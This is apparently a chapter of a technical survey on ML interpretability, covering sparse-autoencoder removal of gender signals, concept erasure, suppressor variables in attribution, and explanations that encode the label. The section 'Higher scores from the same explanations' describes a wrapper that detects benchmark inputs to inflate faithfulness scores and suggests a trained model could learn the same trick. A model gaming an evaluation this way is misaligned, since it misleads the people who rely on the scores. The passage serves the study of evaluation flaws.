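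A high score does not always mean that the gender signal has been removed. Classifiers built on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while those built on the larger Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, and training batch size also affected how much they relied on each. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the rule of removing gender features if profession accuracy is initially lower than gender accuracy, and profession features otherwise. For professors and nurses on Gemma, the best removal raised gender accuracy from 64 to 83 per cent and lowered profession accuracy from 86 to 65. This shows that an autoencoder can separate the two signals, but the resulting classifier is worse at its intended task of predicting profession.

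### How well current autoencoders do

*SAEBench* compares more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, usually by removing 20 features. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy, performed best. It reproduced the model's activity slightly less accurately than some other types, so reconstruction accuracy poorly predicts how well an autoencoder separates gender from profession. The Matryoshka autoencoder's advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M.

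Most types of autoencoder scored worse as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger autoencoder splits a broad concept into many narrow ones. A single feature for "female" might become separate features for pronouns, first names and family roles, and removing 20 of them would leave more of the concept behind. Removing more features did not generally reverse the trend.

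The absolute scores can be very low. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight autoencoders for Pythia-70M and removed the 20 features most strongly linked to gender. They tested two ways of combining the autoencoders and compared each with a single large autoencoder that had the same total number of features. The two methods were boosting, in which each autoencoder learns to reproduce what the previous ones missed, and naive bagging, in which the autoencoders differ only in their random starting weights.

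| Professions | One large autoencoder | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Boosting did best, but its score of 0.066 would be an improvement of only 2 points on a 31-point gap like the one in the SHIFT experiment. Bagging may have done worst because the eight autoencoders contain near-copies of the same gender features, so removing 20 features leaves many duplicates.

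These scores do not show that gender is inseparable from profession in Pythia-70M, because they depend heavily on the autoencoder and on the number of features removed. In the 2024 paper, removing features from one well-chosen autoencoder for the same model raised profession accuracy from 59 to 90 per cent. That autoencoder used a newer design, TopK, which fixes the number of active features. Gadgil and colleagues used an older design and trained it on half as much text.

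Training methods are still changing. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require the direction that detects each feature and the direction that writes it back to have an inner product of 1. This improved the score on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training scored slightly higher when up to about 110 features were active at once, and the new method scored higher when more were active.

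### Erasing gender as a direction

Linear concept erasure is an older and simpler alternative. It needs no autoencoder and applies one projection $P$, a matrix that removes certain directions from the activity, so that no linear classifier can recover gender from what remains. The danger is that those directions also carry information about profession. A method called SPLICE, from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), adds a condition to prevent this. If $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between the activity and gender, and $\Sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the activity and profession, it requires

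$$
P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}
$$

and chooses the projection that changes the activity least. On Bias in Bios, SPLICE tended to preserve average and worst-group accuracy better than other erasure methods when gender and profession were highly correlated. Keeping the covariance does not guarantee that the classifier keeps its accuracy, however.

When the data contain only male professors and female nurses, the gender labels match the profession labels, so $\Sigma_{xz}$ equals $\Sigma_{xy}$ up to sign, and no projection can remove one while preserving the other. Plain erasure would remove profession along with gender. Marks and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with linear erasure because, they argued, erasure needs labelled data in which the two are not perfectly correlated. Where such data exist, erasure offers a mathematical guarantee and does not require interpreting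 features. *SAEBench* also reports that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of its tasks.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) compares LEOPARD, a method based on linear projections, with FaRM and KRaM on Bias in Bios. FaRM and KRaM erased gender more thoroughly but lost more information about profession. Linear projections involve the same trade-off, because removing gender thoroughly often means removing many directions.

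### Features or words as the explanation

A reader can check an explanation in terms of words by finding "she" in the biography, deleting it and running the classifier again. Checking an explanation in terms of features is less direct, because it depends on a person's description of what each feature responds to. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature by topic and overlooked its grammatical role, such as responding only to plural nouns. The error term has no description, and it may carry some of the gender signal.

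A feature's description can also be right about most cases but not all. *SAEBench* describes a problem called absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one already covers. Since every mother is female, an autoencoder can activate fewer features by learning one for "mother" and another for "female, except mothers". Someone who saw the second feature respond to "she", "her" and "Ms" would reasonably label it "female", but switching it off would leave the "mother" feature active.

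One feature can stand for many words and respond to them in context, so an investigator can remove a signal without listing every way of expressing it. Separate features may also be involved in recognising gender and in using it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller switched off features in Gemma-2-9B that contributed to stereotypes about professions. This reduced race and gender stereotypes without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups from names. Deleting the names from the text would have prevented both the stereotyping and the recognition.

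The SHIFT results can also be used to estimate how much information about profession is lost when the gender features are removed. Before retraining, accuracy was 4.5 points below that of the classifier trained on balanced data, and retraining closed the gap. The remaining features therefore held enough information about profession, but the old classifier weighted them badly. Retraining might not recover all the lost accuracy on a harder task, such as distinguishing midwives from obstetricians, if many of the relevant words were themselves gendered.

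Removing gender information, even cleanly, can lower overall accuracy where the stereotype usually holds. SHIFT with retraining lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 95.1 per cent on biographies that matched the stereotype and raised it from 24.5 to 91.1 per cent on those that conflicted with it. If those rates stayed the same in other populations, the original classifier would be more accurate overall only where more than 94 per cent of biographies matched the stereotype, and it would still misclassify three quarters of the male nurses and female professors there.

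## A noise pattern the model has to subtract

Gender misled the biography classifier because it predicted profession in the training data. A feature can also have a large effect on a model's output without predicting the label at all. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model compares each reading with what is usual for the patient's age. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call a feature like age a suppressor variable. It is statistically independent of the label but improves predictions because the model can use it to remove noise from another feature.

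A suppressor has no correlation with the label, but people can easily mistake it for a spurious correlation because a heatmap shows that a feature matters, not why. If a heatmap highlights the background lighting in a photograph, an expert who knows that lighting has no bearing on the label may conclude that the model has learned a shortcut. Forcing the model to ignore the lighting could then make it less accurate.

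### Two features and one subtraction

Haufe, Meinecke and others gave a minimal example in a 2014 paper on brain imaging, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Let $z$ be the label signal, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let $e$ be noise that is independent of it. The first feature contains both and the second contains only the noise:

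$$
x_1 = z + e, \qquad x_2 = e, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z
$$

The model $f$ recovers the signal exactly. Suppose that $z$ is 2 or −2, $e$ is 3 or −3, and all four combinations are equally common:

| $z$ | $e$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| −2 | −3 | −5 | −3 | −2 |

A model that sees only $x_2$ can do no better than guess the class. With $x_1$ alone, the best single cut-off classifies three of the four cases correctly. The difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ classifies all four correctly.

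In the first row, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so both features look equally important. Gradient times input gives $1 \times 5 = 5$ and $-1 \times 3 = -3$. The score for $x_2$ is more than half as large as that for $x_1$, and its negative sign suggests that $x_2$ is evidence against the class. But in the second row, which has the same label, $x_2$ scores +3. The scores also grow with the noise. If $e$ were 30, they would be 32 and −30, while the output would still be 2.

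Covariance gives a different answer. It measures whether two quantities rise and fall together across the whole dataset. All the averages here are zero, so it is simply the average product:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Cov}(x_1, f) &= \tfrac{1}{4}(10 - 2 - 2 + 10) = 4\\
\text{Cov}(x_2, f) &= \tfrac{1}{4}(6 - 6 - 6 + 6) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The second feature gets zero because the model has removed the noise from its output, and $x_2$ contains nothing else.

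Deletion tests are consistent with the gradient. Setting $x_2$ to zero in the first row changes the output from 2 to 5. Over all four rows, deleting $x_2$ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 9, and deleting $x_1$ raises it to 13. A benchmark that rewards attribution methods for finding features whose deletion increases the model's error therefore rewards them for highlighting suppressors.

But if the noise had been absent in the first row, $x_1$ would have been 2 and $x_2$ would have been 0, so the output would have stayed at 2. The difference between removing the noise and deleting $x_2$ matters for counterfactual pairs. Painting a translucent watermark out of a photograph also restores the pixels underneath it, which corresponds to removing $e$. If a model subtracts the watermark perfectly, its output will not change. Greying out only the part of the watermark beside the object corresponds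 to deleting $x_2$ and may change the output a great deal.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work out the scores for a more general case, in which the two features have correlated but not identical noise. If $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise, the weights of the best linear model satisfy

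$$
\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}
$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't exclude the suppressor. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, counterfactual explanations, and interventional and observational SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. The methods that gave it zero all used statistics of the training data as well as the model.

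### Weights and patterns

The 2014 paper distinguishes a model's weights, which describe how to extract the signal from the features, from the pattern that the signal leaves in the features. In the example,

$$
\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} z + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} e
$$

so the pattern is (1, 0), while the weights are (1, −1). The weights have to cancel the noise, and so they depend on how the noise enters the features. If the noise were twice as strong in $x_2$, the weights would become (1, −½), although the signal would still appear only in $x_1$.

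For a linear model with weights $w$, the pattern $a$ is

$$
a = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, x)\, w}{\text{Var}(f)}
$$

where $\text{Cov}(x, x)$ is the matrix of covariances between the features. In the example, this gives

$$
a = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 13 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The division by the variance only rescales the result, and some accounts leave it out.

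We can read $a$ as the pattern of the label signal only if the model is linear, the noise is uncorrelated with the label, and we have enough representative data to estimate the covariances. The model must also have removed as much of the noise as it can. If it had instead learned $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$, its output would be $z + \tfrac{1}{2}e$, which has a covariance of 8.5 with $x_1$ and 4.5 with $x_2$. The second feature would then appear in the pattern because some of its noise remains in the output.

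Like an observational Shapley value, a pattern can highlight a timestamp that the model ignores, because the timestamp and the model's output both correlate with the label. A pattern therefore does not measure how much the model relies on a feature.

### Pattern-based attribution

PatternAttribution (Kindermans et al., 2018) avoids this by multiplying each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern. A feature then gets a high score only if it carries the signal and the model uses it. The method treats an input as the sum of a signal $s$, which varies with the output, and a distractor $d$, which doesn't. A well-trained linear model satisfies $w^\top d = 0$. In the first row of the example, $s = (2, 0)$ and $d = (3, 3)$.

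Researchers who generate the data know this split. For an ordinary network, the method has to estimate it one neuron at a time, from the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output. The estimate for a ReLU neuron uses only inputs that activate it. In the backward pass, the method replaces the weights $w$ with $w \odot a$, the entry-by-entry product. One difficulty is that the "signal" for a neuron inside the network is whatever varies with that neuron's output, which includes the noise if the neuron detects noise.

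Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, tested PatternAttribution on the same two features, but with a target that rises with $z$ and then stays flat once $z$ exceeds 1. It gave $x_2$ almost no credit. On the flat part, however, it gave $x_1$ none either, because the gradient there is zero. Integrated gradients handled the flat part but credited $x_2$. Their combined method averages the pattern-adjusted gradients along the path from the baseline and passed both tests. For the original linear model and the first row of the table, the scores are:

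| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, or integrated gradients from zero | 5 | −3 |
| PatternAttribution | 2 | 0 |
| Pattern-guided integrated gradients | 5 | 0 |

PatternAttribution assigns the whole output of 2 to the feature that carries the signal. The combined method gives $x_1$ a score of 5, which still includes the noise, so its scores no longer add up to the output.

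Schwarzenberg and Castle also compared the combined method with nine others on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, by replacing the patches each method ranked highest with their average colour. The network's confidence fell fastest with the combined method. This is weak evidence that the method handles suppressors correctly, because methods score better on a deletion test when they highlight suppressors.

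*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses the word "distractor" differently. There, a contextual distractor is any feature that lowers the class score when added to the rest of the image. The paper's example is a spurious signal, a red marker that appears on every training picture of a dog and lowers the score for "cat". The suppressor $x_2$ in the first row above also meets this definition, since adding it lowers the output from 5 to 2, so the definition does not separate spurious signals from suppressors.

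### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built suppressors into images. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and contains T-shaped or L-shaped Tetris blocks on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other. The second task multiplies the shape with the background instead of adding it. In the third, the shapes move and rotate. In the fourth, each image contains both a T and an L, and the label depends on whether one is brighter than the background and the other darker.

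Every task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in each pixel, the same noise after smoothing, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. That makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. Smoothing creates the suppressors by making neighbouring pixels similar. A pixel just outside the T then reveals much of the noise underneath the T, which a model can subtract.

The models' accuracy suggests that they did so. In the simplest task, a linear model reached 89.7 per cent on the unsmoothed background, where the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the mixture. On the smoothed background it reached 100 per cent, although the shape's weight was only 0.02. In a smaller version with 8 × 8 pixels, accuracy rose from 88.9 to 99.9 per cent even though the weight fell from 0.18 to 0.0125.

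The researchers applied 16 attribution methods to a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They measured the share of attribution that fell on the shapes and how far the attribution would have to move to match them. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases. The drop in the share of attribution on the shapes was clearest when the shapes moved, and there a simple edge-detection filter beat nearly every attribution method. PatternAttribution and the related PatternNet, which passes back the patterns alone, did well on the linear task and best when a fixed T and L appeared in every image. They did worse when the shapes moved, perhaps because a moving shape leaves no fixed pattern in the pixels.

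*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype website where developers can upload an attribution method and see it ranked on such data. Besides the Tetris shapes, the planned datasets include brain scans from 1,007 healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added to each image. The model has to tell round lesions from irregular ones, and the surrounding tissue can act as a suppressor. A third dataset places two blobs of signal on the left of an 8 × 8 image and two blobs of noise along the top, so that one of each overlaps in the top left corner. The top right blob is a pure suppressor, like $x_2$.

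These benchmarks count any attribution outside the label-relevant shapes as false. *EXACT* says that the model should ideally learn only from those shapes, but acknowledges that models also use suppressors. If a linear model reaches 100 per cent accuracy by subtracting the background, a map that highlights the background may describe the model correctly. A low score could therefore mean either that the attribution method misdescribes the model or that it correctly shows the model's use of suppressors.

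### Whether credit for a suppressor is an error

Haufe and colleagues argue that, for most purposes, a method should give feature $x_j$ a nonzero score only if $x_j$ is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and propose it as a minimum requirement. A doctor who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence assumes that the property holds, as does a scientist who looks for genes linked to a disease.

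Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how badly a reader can go wrong without it. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose $G$ depends on carbohydrate intake $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), and on noise $U$:

$$
G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U
$$

Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and what they eat for breakfast has no bearing on who has it. But with a glucose reading of $G = 125$ and the noise level in the paper, the probability of diabetes is about 96 per cent if carbohydrate intake $C$ is 20 and 3 per cent if $C$ is 60, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. Observational Shapley values therefore give a high carbohydrate intake a negative score. Eating a larger breakfast would change neither the predicted risk nor the disease, because it would raise the glucose reading by exactly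 the amount that a good model subtracts. Someone could still misread the negative score as advice to eat more at breakfast.

The opposite position rests on a narrower view of attribution's purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as dividing a single prediction into contributions from the features, and separates this from questions about causes. By this definition, −3 is the right score for $x_2$, because the model computes $x_1 - x_2$. A developer deciding which inputs to drop needs that score, since a model without $x_2$ makes more mistakes. Anyone who maintains the system needs it too, because if a recalibrated sensor started to report $x_2$ at twice its value, the first row would give $5 - 6 = -1$, the wrong class.

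The two definitions correspond to the two meanings of ground truth, the process behind the data and the behaviour of the model, and each is correct for its own question. Someone looking for a spurious signal needs to know both whether the model uses the feature and whether the feature predicts the label. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about sex or race in a hiring model, where a nonzero weight may mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features.

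In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, networks trained with the watermark on half the cats and half the dogs had an AUROC of about 0.89 whether the test photographs had uneven watermarks, balanced watermarks or none. The watermark did not predict the animal in their training data, so there was no shortcut to correct. Networks trained without the watermark scored 0.87 on the balanced photographs, so training with it apparently helped the other networks ignore or subtract it. The attribution maps hardly distinguished the networks trained on balanced watermarks from those that used the watermark as a shortcut, although comparing the watermark with the training labels would have done so immediately.

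Checking features one at a time, however, can miss features that predict the label only in combination. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither feature predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe make this argument with values of 0 and 1, for which it fails because each feature then carries some information about the label. Under the statistical association property, neither feature would get credit, although neither is merely removing noise from the other.

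Their solution, cc-Shapley, still considers features in combination, but it changes how the Shapley formula treats the other features $S$. Instead of observing their values, it asks what would happen if someone set them from outside:

$$
\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_j, \text{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(S)]
$$

Setting a patient's glucose by intervention breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate for breakfast no longer helps predict the disease. Carbohydrate intake gets a score of exactly zero, and its usefulness counts towards the score for glucose. The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and it assumes that each variable means the same thing in every example. Pixels usually don't meet this assumption, because the same pixel may show a cat in one photograph and a watermark in the next.

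## Explanations that give away the answer by what they select

For most data, nobody can list the correct features to check an explanation against. An alternative is to hide every feature the explanation did not select and measure how well a model predicts the label from those that remain. If ten words of a film review are enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film, those words presumably matter.

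However, the choice of features can itself carry information. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that keeps a full stop when its prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. A classifier trained alongside this selector can learn the code and recover every prediction from one punctuation mark. In such cases, which researchers call encoding, the explanation scores perfectly but gives the reader no evidence.

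### Why joint training leads to encoding

LIME must query a model many times to explain each input. L2X and INVASE avoid this by training one network, the selector, to pick the important features of any input in a single pass. A second network, the predictor, receives only those features and predicts the label. The rationale models that Zhou and colleagues tested on planted articles have the same two parts.

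Let $s$ be the set of selected features and $m(x, s)$ the input with all other features replaced by a mask value. INVASE trains both networks together to maximise

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda |s|\big]
$$

where $q_{\text{pred}}$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label and $\lambda$ is a charge for each selected feature. L2X instead fixes the number of features in advance. Neither method distinguishes what the selected values reveal from what their positions reveal.

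The positions of the selected features can convey a lot of information. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a selector that keeps at most one pixel has 785 options, and ten are enough to identify the digit. With up to two pixels it has 307,721 options, enough to convey fine differences in confidence as well. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to the joint objective selects at most one feature. The penalty for extra features, which is meant to keep explanations short, favours encoding because real evidence usually takes more features than a code does.

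Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan helps predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image and pass on only that image. The predictor can infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, but a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that troponin mattered. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature and prove that the joint objective favours leaving such features out.

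### Scoring with randomly masked inputs

Training a fresh classifier on the masked inputs does not solve the problem, because it can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with random masks. For each feature, a coin toss $r_i$ decides whether the evaluator sees it, and training maximises

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y \mid m(x,r))\big], \qquad r_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)
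$$

The coin tosses are independent of the input, so the pattern of the mask carries no information about the label. At best, the evaluator can learn the probability of the label given the values in any subset of features. A lone full stop carries almost no information about a review, so the evaluator's prediction from it should be close to a guess.

With 11 features there are only 2,048 subsets, so the researchers could check EVAL-X against a separate model for each subset, which would be infeasible with 784 pixels. EVAL-X gave AUROCs 0.001 to 0.027 lower than the separate models did, and the same method came first in both evaluations.

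The researchers' explanation method, REAL-X, trains its selector against a predictor that learns from random masks in the same way. Encoding the answer in the selection then doesn't help the selector, because the predictor never learns to decode it. For comparison, they built BASE-X, which uses similar optimisation but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

In three artificial datasets, the sign of one feature, the control flow feature, determined which of the other ten affected the label. REAL-X selected this feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. However, REAL-X was less selective, and in one dataset 10.7 per cent of the features it chose were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

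The results on MNIST show how misleading a jointly trained predictor's accuracy can be:

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X did little better than guessing among ten digits, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. For each method, the researchers chose the smallest selection that kept the method's own accuracy within 5 per cent of that of a model given every pixel. For L2X this was a single pixel, whose value cannot identify a digit. L2X might have shown more real evidence with a larger selection.

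REAL-X also lost 7 points, although its predictor and EVAL-X learned from the same kind of masks. Its selector may have learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor.

On chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts, accuracy fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent for L2X and from 74.3 to 51.7 per cent for BASE-X, both close to chance for two classes. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came next with 2.29.

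### Higher scores from the same explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that developers can raise scores of this kind without improving the explanations. They began with ERASER, a benchmark for language models that queries the model itself instead of a separate evaluator. Let $f$ be the model's confidence in its original prediction, $e$ the highlighted words and $x \setminus e$ the rest of the text. The two scores are

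$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{sufficiency} &= f(e) - f(x)\\
\text{comprehensiveness} &= f(x) - f(x \setminus e)
\end{aligned}
$$

Both should be high if the highlighted words are what the model relies on.

The researchers put a wrapper around the model. A second network detects whether an input is a complete text, the highlighted words alone, or a text with those words removed. For a complete text, the wrapper returns the model's usual answer. It sets the confidence to 1 for the highlighted words alone and to 0 for a text without them. This changes the answers to the benchmark's artificial inputs but leaves predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews the same.

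With the wrapper, comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention. For randomly highlighted words, the sum of the two scores, which can be at most 1, rose from −0.05 to 0.77, far above the 0.37 for LIME without the wrapper. The published figures for random words are identical on a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error. However, random words with the wrapper also beat every unwrapped method on two other datasets, MultiRC and Evidence Inference.

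Although nobody would build this wrapper by accident, a model trained to score well on the benchmark could plausibly learn the same trick, because the detector correctly identified 85 to 94 per cent of inputs based on film reviews.

EVAL-X is less vulnerable to this because it is trained on masked texts, but Hsia and colleagues found two ways to raise its scores. In one, the selector takes the classifier's prediction and shows the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5 per cent. EVAL-X's was 61.5 per cent with one such word, 83.7 with ten and 92.4 with a hundred. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10 points as a sign of encoding, so their test did not flag this selector when it showed ten or more words.

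The other way is to search the review for a word that makes EVAL-X give the desired answer. With access to the evaluator, one word is enough to match the classifier's accuracy exactly. Without that access, the researchers trained four imitations of it and combined their votes. A single word then gave EVAL-X an accuracy of 84.0 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the predictions being encoded.

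The first selector arguably does show some evidence, since a word such as "terrible" is a good reason to think that a review is negative. But the reader cannot see that the selector would have left out "superb" in the same review.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, separate the two sources of information. Let $v$ be the set of selected features, $a$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 if the explanation selects exactly $v$. An explanation encodes if, for some set of explanations that occurs with positive probability,

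$$
y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a
$$

An explanation encodes the label if someone who already knows the values of the selected features can learn more about the label from the fact that the explanation selected them. A full stop, for example, reveals nothing about a review's label until the reader learns that the selector chose it over a comma. The typical words can also encode the label, because the selector chose them after a classifier had processed the whole review. An explanation that always selects the same features cannot encode the label.

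The definition also covers control flow features. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair coins that show 0 or 1. The label copies $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$, with a 10 per cent chance of error. An explanation shows whichever of $a$ and $b$ the label copies, but not $c$. When $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$ and 0.5 if $c = 0$, or 0.7 on average. But the explanation selects $a$ only if $c = 1$, so seeing $a$ selected raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9.

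EVAL-X does not know why the explanation selected $a$ and so uses 0.7. The average log-probability that it gives to the correct label is

$$
0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44
$$

Always showing $a$ scores −0.61, and always showing $c$ scores −0.69. Showing $c$ together with the coin that matters scores −0.33, the best possible result. The best explanation overall therefore doesn't encode, but the highest-scoring explanation that shows only one coin does.

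Puli and colleagues prove in general that no explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score encodes. They call this property weak detection. Strong detection would require every explanation that doesn't encode to score higher than every one that does, and the coin example shows that EVAL-X doesn't meet this requirement. ROAR and FRESH, two tests that reward an explanation if the features it leaves out no longer predict the label, fail even weak detection. They give the encoding explanation in the coin example a perfect score because the two coins it leaves out carry no information about the label.

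The proof for EVAL-X applies to log-probabilities. When Puli and colleagues used accuracy or AUROC instead, several encoding explanations tied with the best one. Hsia and colleagues also measured accuracy and AUROC, which may partly explain why their selectors were not detected. The proof also assumes that the evaluator is accurate, but the search for words that sway EVAL-X exploits the evaluator's errors.

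To achieve strong detection, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty:

$$
\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big]
$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information about the label the choice of features adds beyond their values, and the average is zero only if the explanation does not encode. For any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough $\alpha$ provably ranks the pair correctly. The required $\alpha$ grows as the encoding gets weaker, so a fixed value, such as the 20 in the paper's experiments, could miss weak encoding. If two labels are equally common, a non-encoding explanation cannot score below −0.69, so a lower score indicates encoding, provided the estimates are accurate.

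Puli and colleagues tested this on images made of four patches, with colours on the left and two animals on the right. The colour determined which animal gave the image its label. The encoding explanation, which showed only the relevant animal, scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, compared with −0.61 for always showing the bottom animal. STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring the encoding explanation −0.87 and the other −0.61. When REAL-X was limited to one patch, it produced the encoding explanation for every image. Its training prevents codes such as the full stop, but when it can select only one feature, it can still leave out the one that determines which of the others matters.

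Language models' explanations can encode the answer in the same way. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3 on reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. A second sentence was either a closing remark or an instruction to swap the adjectives. In more than 70 per cent of the data analysed, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which one applied. The prompt told the model to include all the words it had looked at but also to select as few words as possible, and the second instruction may have contributed to the omission.

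Ordinary attribution methods can also give away the answer by what they select. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) retrained models on inputs masked by such methods and found that the masks for the datasets with the most complex logical rules consistently carried extra information. According to *Don't be fooled* (2023), attributions computed for the predicted class can make that class seem more likely than it is.

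### Hiding which features are missing

A more recent remedy, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), keeps joint training but makes the mask harder to read. The paper illustrates the problem with a café whose profit depends on sales of hot chocolate in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. If the mask replaces hidden values with 0, the two networks can use a temperature of 0 as a code for "warm". The explanations for warm days then omit temperature, even though it affects profit on those days too.

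The paper proves that the networks can omit such a feature at least as often as its most common range occurs without losing accuracy. When the two ranges are equally likely, that is half the time. In the paper's tests, INVASE identified the feature in about 51 per cent of cases and L2X in about 58 per cent. REAL-X, which could choose how many features to show, always identified it.

Their method, Hide&Seek, replaces hidden features with random values from the data, so the predictor cannot easily distinguish them from visible ones. Its median success rate was also 100 per cent, and it ran in 5 seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X. The theoretical guarantee requires replacement values that fit the visible features. In practice, Ellinson and colleagues drew each feature separately, which could produce unusual combinations that a predictor might learn to recognise. They found no sign of this,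 even when the features were strongly correlated.

### When the tag predicts better than the lesion

A spurious signal can pass all of these tests, because its value really does predict the label. Take an invented set of skin images, half benign and half malignant. A tag matches the diagnosis in 95 per cent of the images and the shape of the lesion matches it in 80 per cent, with independent errors. An explanation that shows only the tag has an EVAL-X score of

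$$
0.95 \ln 0.95 + 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx -0.20
$$

The shape alone scores −0.50 and the two together score −0.16. With 0.05 subtracted per feature, as in two of Jethani and colleagues' artificial datasets, the tag alone scores higher (−0.25) than both features together (−0.26). The penalty in STRIPE-X makes no difference, because an explanation that always shows the tag does not encode.

Puli and colleagues mention that an evaluator may make errors because it relies on shortcut features. In this example, however, the evaluator is correct about its data, and a more accurate estimate would give the same ranking.

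Now suppose that someone balances the data, so that the tag matches the diagnosis only 50 per cent of the time while the shape still matches it 80 per cent of the time. The scores before the charge for each feature become:

| Explanation | Original data | Balanced data, retrained evaluator | Balanced data, original evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | −0.20 | −0.69 | −1.52 |
| Shape | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
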